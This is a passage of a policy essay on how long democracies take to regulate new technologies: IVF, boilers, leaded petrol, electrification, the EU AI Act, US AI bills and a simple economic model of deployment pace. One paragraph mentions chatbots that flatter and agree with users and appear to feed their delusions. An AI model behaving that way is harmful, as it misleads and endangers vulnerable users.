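Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham in July 1978. Britain passed its law on the subject twelve years later. The main dispute in those years was over whether scientists should be free to experiment on human embryos, so hardly any of the time was spent discovering dangers in IVF.

The government appointed a committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended creating a licensing authority for clinics and laboratories, and making it a crime to keep an embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Members knew that people who believe an embryo is a person from conception would find any such limit unacceptable. They chose 14 days partly because the first trace of the future spinal cord appears soon afterwards and partly because a number of days is easy to check.

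Parliament nearly banned embryo research instead. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to do so, but opponents used up the time available for it. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a voluntary body to approve and inspect clinics. Scientists and patients' groups spent the next five years explaining what the research was for, including tests that could spare families a severe inherited disease. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit research up to 14 days. The Act passed that November, and the new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began licensing clinics in August 1991.

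So a faster Parliament would probably have passed a very different law. People who think the 1990 Act was wise can say that MPs used the time to learn, though Powell's supporters could reply that a well-organised lobby used it to change the result. Either way, Britain debated the law without having to stop IVF, which a voluntary body supervised in the meantime.

Regulation under the Act was much slower to deal with the main medical risk. Clinics often transferred several embryos at once to improve the chance of pregnancy. This led to many twins and triplets, who are more likely to be born early and to die. In 2008, about one in four IVF births in Britain was still a multiple birth. The authority began setting clinics a maximum multiple birth rate the following year, three decades after Louise Brown's birth.

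The United States had its first IVF birth in 1981 and still has no comparable national licensing body. Both countries faced the same technology at about the same time, so the speed of the technology cannot explain why only one legislated.

### How the starting date changes the lag

With the rule held fixed, the length of the delay in these three cases depends heavily on when the clock starts.

| Case and rule | Years from first use | Years from first evidence of harm | Years from a key study |
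|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers, 1852 Act | 45 | 36 | 16 (Franklin Institute, 1836) |
| Leaded petrol, 1973 limits | 50 | 49 | 8 (Patterson, 1965) |
| IVF, 1990 Act | 12 | No agreed date | 6 (Warnock, 1984) |

The table can support either the claim that democracies are hopelessly slow or a defense of them, depending on whether one uses the first column or the last. The figures also depend on which rule counts as the government's response. For boilers, counting the ineffective Act of 1838 would shorten every figure in the row by 14 years.

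The last column comes closest to separating late knowledge from late action. Engineers could not have written a good boiler law in 1824, because they did not know why boilers exploded. They knew by 1836, but a good law took another 16 years, while people spread the knowledge, argued about the Constitution and lived with a bad first law. Officials knew from the beginning that the lead additive in petrol could kill, but not what small doses did to the public, and they left the companies selling it to find out. The delay over IVF was mostly about values. Slowing deployment would have helped most with boilers, provided that somebody was running the experiments.

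These technologies are also not typical. A case usually becomes famous because many people died or because an important law followed. Hunter noted that legislators responded less to total losses and relative risks than to "the shock of individual disasters", and later writers choose their examples in much the same way. The telex is not remembered as a failure of government, because a court settled how contract law applied to it and business carried on. Feared technologies that turned out to be harmless also rarely appear on lists of regulatory delay.

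Some bad cases are also missing because their harms were never concentrated in a single disaster. Issues in Science and Technology gives the example of the polygraph, which a police officer in California began using in 1921. American courts soon refused to accept its results, but employers still used it, and by 1983 Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million tests a year for job screening. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them. Governments sometimes act quickly, too. Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted binding rules for recombinant DNA research two years after scientists met to discuss its risks. Decades of delay are therefore possible, but we can't tell from a list of famous cases how common they are.

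### What adoption statistics measure

Economists have collected a far larger and less selective sample, though it measures a different kind of delay. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates how long 15 technologies took to get from invention to use in each of 166 countries. The data run from 1820 to 2003, and the technologies include steamships, railways, telephones, electricity and the internet.

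For many countries nobody recorded the year in which a technology arrived, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from how use grew afterwards. Leaving out the terms for national income, their equation looks like this:

y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − v − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses in year t, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens. Between the first and tenth years after arrival, ln(t − v − D) rises by 2.3, but between the fiftieth and fifty-ninth it rises by less than 0.2. If a country's use is growing along a steep, bending curve, the technology probably arrived recently. Applied to the tonnage of steam and motor ships, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959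 for Nigeria.

The average adoption lag was 47 years and the median 35. The published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), gives an average of 45. Comin and Hobijn left out almost a third of their estimates because the method implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before anyone invented it. They also found that lags had been shrinking for two centuries. If one technology was invented ten years after another, its lag was 4.3 years shorter on average, and the trend was about as strong before 1950 as after it.

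The 47 years measure how long technologies took to reach countries, not how long societies needed to understand them. The figure includes Nigeria's long wait for steamships, which is not evidence of how quickly Americans learned that boilers explode. Most of the learning about a technology's effects in a country would begin after it arrives, when the measured period has already ended. If anything, late adopters should find learning easier because they can study the countries that went first.

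*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies, including solar power and mobile networks. The average is 41 years, but the figures vary widely: 117 years for mechanical spindles, 51 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G.

The recent figures probably exaggerate the acceleration. The 4G data count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The data also end in 2023, so a technology launched in 2009 could not show a lag of more than 14 years, and the average omits countries it has not yet reached. Starting dates are a problem here too. The paper dates the electric car to a 1973 General Motors prototype, although Americans were buying electric cars in the 1890s. But the broad trend does not depend on these cases. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You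 Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries caught up with one another three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones.

A technology can also arrive in a country without being used heavily there, and Comin and Mestieri's model in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) distinguishes the two. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology only about half as intensively as rich ones, even after allowing for its later arrival. Most of the disagreement about AI concerns this gap between having a technology and making full use of it.

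### Electrification

The electric motor is the standard example of a technology that started quickly but spread slowly. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882. David (1990) remarked that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". He reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both shares took roughly another two decades to reach 50%.

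Factory owners had sensible reasons to electrify slowly. Their steam-powered plants still worked, and David argues, in a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, that replacing them was unprofitable until they wore out. Many owners who did buy a motor first used it to turn the overhead shafts and belts that steam had turned, which saved little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft. That usually required a new building and new ways of managing it.

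Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped after the First World War, about forty years after Edison's station opened. Electricity was probably not the only cause. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, Paul David and Gavin Wright reject a purely technological explanation.

Electrification shows that a technology can be famous and commercially available for decades before it changes how most people work. But its dangers can appear sooner. In 1885, a bad connection could electrocute someone regardless of how many other people had electric light.

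### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and to take about as long to have its effects. In slides with the same title, based on the essay, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains the reasoning by describing four stages. Developers produce a model with new abilities, then turn it into products. Users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Each stage takes time, and a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones. They point out that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models almost a year after their release, until OpenAI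 made the software choose a model automatically. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the last century, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

A breakthrough in the laboratory does not refute the theory, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly. Evidence that organisations were reorganising much faster than in the past would count against it.

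They agree with supporters of pacing that most benefits and harms come from deployment, so governments should concentrate on it. But they argue that if AI will spread slowly anyway, society already has time to adapt. Narayanan's slides recommend making institutions more resilient and helping AI to spread. On this view, adding legal limits to the natural limits on AI's spread would mainly delay the benefits.

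The weak point in this argument is the assumption that governments will use the time that slow adoption gives them. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can say what AI's social effects will be in three to five years, even if the technology stopped improving, and they want policymakers to respond nimbly to surprises. But legislatures that act mainly after a crisis are not nimble. Leaded petrol spread for fifty years, and the government did not use that time to study it. oliviahelens makes a different objection in her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. She accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it does not follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies.

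### Trying AI and reorganising around it

AI has reached people much faster than electricity did. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* says the telegraph and the car took about four decades to reach countries around the world, while ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. WIPO attributes the difference to infrastructure. The telegraph needed new wires, whereas ChatGPT's users already had the internet and a phone or computer. In October 2025, less than three years after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

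Firms have been slower. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. That is quick growth, but more than three-quarters of firms still don't report using AI. Reported use may range from one employee drafting emails with AI to a company that has automated its accounts.

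Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, found that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. This looks a little like the factory that bought an electric motor but kept its old shafts, though profits are a crude measure of change and companies may misjudge AI's effect.

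Both sides can point to good data because individuals and organisations adopt AI at different speeds. Individuals have taken it up extremely quickly, since a person can try ChatGPT in a minute, for free and without asking permission. Organisations are slower. A hospital that wants to reorganise its work around AI has to connect old databases, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and perhaps persuade a regulator. Still, the McKinsey figures suggest that large companies are at least starting sooner than factory owners did with electricity.

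Which kind matters depends on the effect. Large changes in employment probably require firms to reorganise, so governments may have years to prepare for most of them. Other harms can arise as soon as a person uses a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor mention AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot that flatters and agrees appears to feed a user's delusions, and admit that both surprised most observers. Effects like these can reach millions of people before companies redesign jobs, so slow business adoption gives legislators no extra time to deal with them.

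### Harm without wide use

Adoption statistics are least useful for harms that a few systems could cause. According to Issues in Science and Technology, scientists first found signs of nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following April the German government had held a secret meeting on its military uses. The United States destroyed Hiroshima less than seven years after the discovery, when nuclear weapons would still have been at almost zero on any adoption curve.

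The AI risks that Amodei wants regulators to test for, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, are closer to this pattern than to electrification. A single group with access to a capable enough model might do great damage before most firms had adopted AI. Slow diffusion could increase the damage if attackers adopted the technology sooner than the hospitals and water companies they attacked, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to adopt it quickly.

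They do not rely on slow diffusion to answer this worry. They write in their guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader could accept one and reject the other. On safety, they argue that people can keep AI systems under control without ensuring that the systems share human goals, and that doing so does not look especially hard. That claim is about engineering and security, so the history of the electric motor cannot settle it.

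## Timed records of lawmaking, from the EU AI Act to Congress

If AI takes decades to change how most people work, even a slow legislature has time to respond to much of AI's impact. Speed matters more for harms that could follow within months of a model's release. Governments keep dated records of lawmaking, so we can measure how slow they are rather than infer it from a few famous disasters.

### How long laws and agency rules take

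Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission proposes a text, then the elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, have to agree on it. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers the 415 laws that completed this process in the 2019–2024 term. They took 20 months on average from proposal to signing. Parliament used an urgent procedure for some of them, mainly to deal with Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. These averaged 1.7 months, compared with 24 months for the others.

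These figures make the EU look slightly faster than it was, because they leave out proposals that never became law. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals during the same term. A 2016 proposal on coordinating social security benefits was still pending in 2024, after national governments had twice rejected a provisional deal.

In the United States, Congress often passes a broad statute and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, timed this second stage for 16 rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took about four years on average, with a range from one year to nearly fourteen. GAO warned that the sample was not representative, and the agencies kept so little data that it was hard to tell which legal requirements took up the time.

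GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) has a fuller record for one agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took 93 months on average. The nine for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took about 55 months. The timetables may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also excused OSHA from steps such as public comment for at least three of the nine.

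| Process | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws, urgent procedure | Commission proposal | Signing | 1.7 months |
| EU laws, all | Commission proposal | Signing | 20 months |
| US agency rules, 16 cases | Agency begins work | Final rule | About 4 years |
| OSHA standards | First public sign of work | Final rule | 7 years 9 months |

Estimates of how long American rulemaking takes depend on which rules are counted. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen found an average of about two and a half years for rules with large economic effects, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* instead gives a median of 13 months and says the problem is specific to particular agencies. The agency that runs Medicare typically takes just over a year.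 The Cato figure includes a few "instantaneous" rules, and GAO found that agencies skipped the proposal stage for about 35% of major rules published from 2003 to 2010.

Cato attributes OSHA's slowness partly to industry, which almost always resists the agency's rules. A strict AI safety rule could face similar resistance, so OSHA's record may be a better guide than Medicare's to how long it would take.

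It is harder to say which procedures cause the delay. According to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, major rules took 4.4 years when the agency invited comments before drafting anything, twice as long as when it didn't. But as Legal Planet points out, agencies may take this extra step because a rule is already complicated or contentious. If so, removing the step might save much less than two years.

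### The EU AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by purpose. It banned a few uses, put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) explains that this design was weak because it did not anticipate large language models with no single purpose. A company could use the same model to write poems or to rank job applicants.

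National governments had started to fill this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days after the release, the Council adopted a position that mentioned general-purpose AI. Parliament added duties for developers of these models in June 2023. That autumn, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models, and negotiators did not settle the matter until December. The final Act puts extra duties on developers of the largest models, which it identifies mainly by the computing power used in training. It became law on 1 August 2024, just over 39 months after the proposal.

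The AI Act was signed in June 2024, after almost 38 months, nearly twice as long as the average EU law takes. It passed at first reading, the earliest stage at which Parliament and the Council can agree. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) gives an average of 17 months for laws passed at that stage.

Yet a faster EU would probably have passed a worse law. If the Act had taken the average 20 months, the institutions would have signed it in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, leaving lawmakers almost no time to learn from it. They would then have needed to amend the Act through the same procedure.

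Most of the law's rules also became binding only some time after it entered into force. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* dates the first bans to February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models to August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were late. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It moves the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

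The first high-risk duties will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. The EU passed the postponement in about eight months. The approaching deadline made speed important to everyone, and the largest companies had no reason to oppose a delay.

### Months of lawmaking and months of AI progress

Tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, show how much AI can change in less than the 39 months of lawmaking. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 29 months later in August 2025.

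Over 2019–2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Later estimates, including one in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), put the doubling time at roughly four months. Dividing the length of the lawmaking by the doubling time gives the number of doublings:

- 39 ÷ 7 ≈ 5.6 doublings, or growth of about 48 times.
- 39 ÷ 4 ≈ 9.8 doublings, or growth of about 860 times.

So if a model could complete a one-hour task when the Commission proposed a law, a later model could complete a 48-hour task by the time the law was in force, or an 860-hour task at the faster rate. The slower rate fits the years in which the EU wrote the AI Act. The faster rate is a guess about how quickly models would improve during work on the next such law, and it assumes the recent trend continues for more than three years. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it could not check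 the 860-hour figure with its present tasks.

METR's measure has other limits. Success half the time is not good enough for most jobs, and tasks that METR can score tend to be tidier than real work. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which cut some recent values by up to 20%, or only about a third of a doubling.

A larger problem is that a more capable model does not necessarily make a law obsolete. A ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material applies equally well to a model with a horizon of one minute or one month, while a list of dangerous tasks to test for would become outdated much faster. The draft AI Act became outdated because companies started selling a different kind of product, which counting doublings would not have predicted. For effects on employment, a more relevant comparison is how quickly firms reorganise around AI, which is much slower.

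### State legislatures

American states have passed far more AI laws than Congress. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts one state law in 2016, 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, while few federal bills passed. State legislatures proposed 629 AI laws in 2024, according to *Five AI policy takeaways from the new Stanford HAI Index Report*, so about 21% passed. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 159 state AI laws in 2025 and another 109 by 1 July 2026.

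Most of these laws impose few requirements on AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) examined 276 state laws from 2023–2025 and found rules specifically for developers or deployers in only 33. Many bills are about the government's own use of AI, including a fifth of those from 2025, according to AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later*. The share of bills that pass is also a poor measure of speed, since legislators introduce some bills mainly to make a point and others duplicate one another.

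California's SB 53 is one of the laws that bind developers. In June 2025, an expert report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended rules on safety disclosure and whistleblowers, and he signed the bill that September. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, so the three months from report to signature understate how long California took. Anthropic supported SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, among other transparency laws. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). In 2026, Illinois added yearly outside audits in its own bill, SB 315.

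States can copy one another quickly once a problem becomes familiar. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and Brennen counts 14 more in the first half of 2026, eight of them in states under full Republican control. Most of the later laws build on the first two, requiring operators to warn users that the chatbot is not human and to address risks such as self-harm.

But the first law on a subject may not last. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems, and two years later the legislature cut back much of it. Colorado would still count as a success in a record that tracks bills only until a governor signs them.

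The federal government has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 some Republican senators wanted to bar states from enforcing AI laws, at first for ten years and later for five, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). That December President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Only 29 states had passed AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier, though Brennen finds no simple pattern linking the drop to federal pressure.

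### Congress and the White House

Congress began early, with nine "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held for senators in 2023. The forums were closed to the press and public. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) complain in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that technology executives had extraordinary access and that the resulting report emphasised funding over safeguards. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data then failed despite bipartisan support.

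Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy also contributed, because it left the public with little understanding of the proposals. They had objected to the closed meetings at the time, and the bills' failure doesn't show that open meetings would have produced a law. But their complaint suggests that senators spent the time learning mainly from the companies they might regulate. Public hearings don't entirely avoid this problem. Stanford HAI finds that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% in 2017 to 37% in 2025.

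Congress has passed some narrow laws. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 covers intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Broader bills have moved slowly even with sponsors in both parties. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. They split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 of the pieces got through the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, a separate bill containing the safety rules for frontier models, was still waiting for a hearing, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

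The White House has acted faster, mostly to limit regulation. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing for new models before release, though it includes some national security measures, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump on internal and external safety audits. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

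That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The House bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust every year. Nobody could train or modify a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The bills would also permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields or could disempower humanity.

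This pause would last until institutions met a condition, so it fits the argument for giving government time better than a fixed-length pause would. But Congress controls the department's budget and the president would control much of its hiring, so either could prolong the pause by failing to staff the department. The OSHA figures suggest that writing the safety rules alone might take years. Both bills were still in committee when The Standard described them.

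### After the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI. The new Congress meets in January 2027, but Trump can veto its bills until January 2029, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If the Democrats vote together, they will need four Republican senators to pass most bills, and eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans to override a veto.

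The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore concludes that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. It expects investigations first, which don't need the president's signature. Senior House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The article gives bipartisan measures, such as limits on chip exports, a better chance of passing. Congress may also be able to act on data centres. In November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would deal partly with their energy costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

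Democrats also disagree among themselves. The Associated Press found in early December that lawmakers had no consensus on which ideas to include in a final law, or on whether it should override state laws. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a single House panel on AI to keep their own jurisdictions. A new cross-party caucus, which cannot pass laws itself, plans to advise Congress quickly when an AI system fails.

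Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. But a compulsory pause would itself have to survive the president's veto.

### Are autocracies faster?

China had binding rules for generative AI almost a year before the AI Act entered into force. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and took public comments for a month. The final rules took effect that August, about four months after the draft. The EU took 39 months to get from the draft AI Act to its entry into force.

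Chinese ministries issued these rules under existing laws, so a fairer comparison is with a regulator in a democracy. Italy's data protection authority acted before China had published its draft. At the end of March 2023, it used EU privacy law to order restrictions on ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. The regulator's power to do this came from legislation that an elected legislature had passed years earlier.

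China's rules also had a different purpose from the AI Act. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The final version dropped or softened some of the draft's demands and exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public. A government that wanted to protect free expression could not have copied these rules, however quickly it acted.

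The early weeks of COVID-19 offer a broader test, since many governments faced the same threat at about the same time. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu et al., 2020) recorded when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, first adopted measures such as closing schools. It estimated how a country's characteristics and other countries' actions affected its chance of acting on a given day. Stronger democracies acted later but were more influenced by what other countries did. Most governments adopted much the same measures within about two weeks in March 2020, so the delay was probably days or weeks.

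Almost every OECD member is a democracy, so the study mainly compares stronger democracies with weaker ones. Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski looked beyond the OECD in *Rights and Deaths* (2020) and also found that democracies were slower to restrict people's freedom. They linked this to the protection of rights. If they are right, some of the delay was deliberate. In both studies, it is hard to separate the effect of a country's political system from the effects of its wealth, its travel links and the honesty of its case reports. For example, an autocracy that conceals an outbreak may appear to have responded early relative to its first reported death.

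More importantly for AI, governments mostly imposed the first COVID restrictions through emergency orders, using powers they already had. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how democracies and autocracies compare at writing a complicated new law. Enow describes another possible advantage for autocracies, imagining that China decides on a Monday to add a new AI model to its surveillance system and has it running nationwide by Friday. Her example concerns how quickly a state can use AI, and deploying a model within a week leaves little time to decide whether to deploy it at all.

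### Making government faster

The Verfassungsblog article describes two responses to the pacing problem: speeding up oversight or slowing down the technology. It regards the first as less controversial and more clearly within the EU's control, but recommends that policymakers keep the second available for emergencies. If governments could write good rules in weeks, the case for making companies wait would be much weaker. But faster procedures would not reveal a technology's long-term effects any sooner, and most would reduce someone's control over the result.

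**Delegated powers** let a legislature settle the main principles and leave updates to an executive body. During the AI Act negotiations, Parliament proposed letting the Commission add or remove whole areas of high-risk use, such as law enforcement. The Commission's own draft would have let it change only particular uses within each area. Such updates avoid the ordinary procedure and could take months instead of years. Parliament and the Council can still object to an update or withdraw the power, but the update becomes law if they do nothing, so a busy legislature might miss an important change.

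Some shortcuts give elected representatives even less say. Article 122 of the EU's main treaty lets the Council adopt certain economic measures during severe difficulties without the European Parliament. The Commission made 14 proposals under it between 2020 and 2023, and Parliament complains that its committees usually received little explanation and had no part in the negotiations.

**Thresholds** can apply a law to new products automatically. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose extra risks, so its developer takes on new duties without another vote. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount, and a fixed number could miss a dangerous small model or cover a harmless large one. Both the AI Act and the Sanders and Casar bills therefore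 let officials change the number. Under the American bills, the official with that power would decide which companies had to stop work.

**Statutory deadlines** are unusual because they can speed up agencies and strengthen the legislature's control at the same time. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, argues for also having default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress once required for hazardous waste. An agency could not then block a rule by delaying it. The OSHA record gives some support to deadlines, but none to default rules. Congress would have to write the default years in advance, and a bad one could bind companies simply because the agency was late.

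**Sunset clauses**, which make a law expire on a set date, may lead legislators to accept an imperfect rule sooner because they know it will end. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would override certain state laws for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision. But opponents can end such a law just by blocking renewal, as they can with a pause that ends on a fixed date. A review clause avoids this by requiring a report while leaving the law in force. This gives more stability than a sunset clause, but the legislature can ignore the report. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) tracks review clauses in EU legislation.

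**Soft law** does not require a bill. The White House accord, for example, committed six competing companies to outside audits in a single document. But no legislature voted on its terms, and the companies and the president can abandon it as quickly as they agreed to it.

**Standing expert bodies** could answer technical questions without waiting for Congress to understand each new model. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give a group of federal agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each. Such a plan would take decisions away from elected politicians and depend heavily on money and staff. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs.

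Expertise does not make such a body independent, either. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. She therefore asks Congress to write specific duties into the statute and let citizens and state attorneys general sue to enforce them. That would make it harder for a president to neutralise the agency, but the statute is likely to take longer if Congress has to agree on more detail.

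## Economic models of how fast to deploy a risky technology

Even a government that could write good rules in weeks would have to decide how quickly a new technology should spread while its effects are uncertain. Economists have built models of this choice, which can show under what conditions a slower pace would do more good than harm. The models cannot measure how dangerous AI is, because economists have to assume a level of danger to use them.

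### A two-period example

Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being bad, and nobody yet knows which it is. At full scale, a good technology brings society benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, while a bad one does damage worth 30 in each. Society can deploy the technology at any scale and expand it later, but can never scale it back. The benefits or damage are proportional to the scale of deployment.

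Full deployment is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 in each period, or 4 in total. That is better than never using the technology, but society could also wait one period, or run a trial at 20% of full scale, before deciding whether to deploy fully. The value of each choice depends on how society learns whether the technology is harmful and whether it can undo a mistake.

| Choice in the first period | Time alone reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth, but society can withdraw the technology |
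|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Run a 20% trial | 7.2 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| Wait | 8 | 2 | 2 |

In the first column, society learns by the second period whether the technology is good or bad, whatever it does in the first. If it has waited, it deploys only a good technology, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it deployed fully at the start, the second period is worth only 2, because it may be stuck with a bad technology. The difference of 6 is the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known. Waiting forgoes the 2 that full deployment would have earned in the first period, so the net gain is 4. The trial earns 0.4 in the first period and 8 from expanding a good technology, but loses 1.2 because the first 20% stays in place even if the technology is bad.

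In the second column, society learns nothing by waiting. It faces the same gamble one period later, so waiting is worth only 2 and the trial is best. If society can also withdraw a bad technology, full deployment becomes the best choice, because a mistake lasts only one period. This fits Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct.

Small changes to the numbers can reverse these rankings. If the chance that the technology is good were above about 86%, full deployment would beat waiting, even if waiting alone would reveal whether it is good. At 95%, full deployment would be worth 16 and waiting 9.5. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about the right pace because one thinks the technology is less likely to be good.

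The trial also has to be able to detect the harm. Suppose it detects a bad technology only one time in four, and society expands the technology whenever the trial finds nothing. The trial is then worth 3.6, slightly less than immediate full deployment. The 1925 study of leaded petrol was a trial of this kind.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

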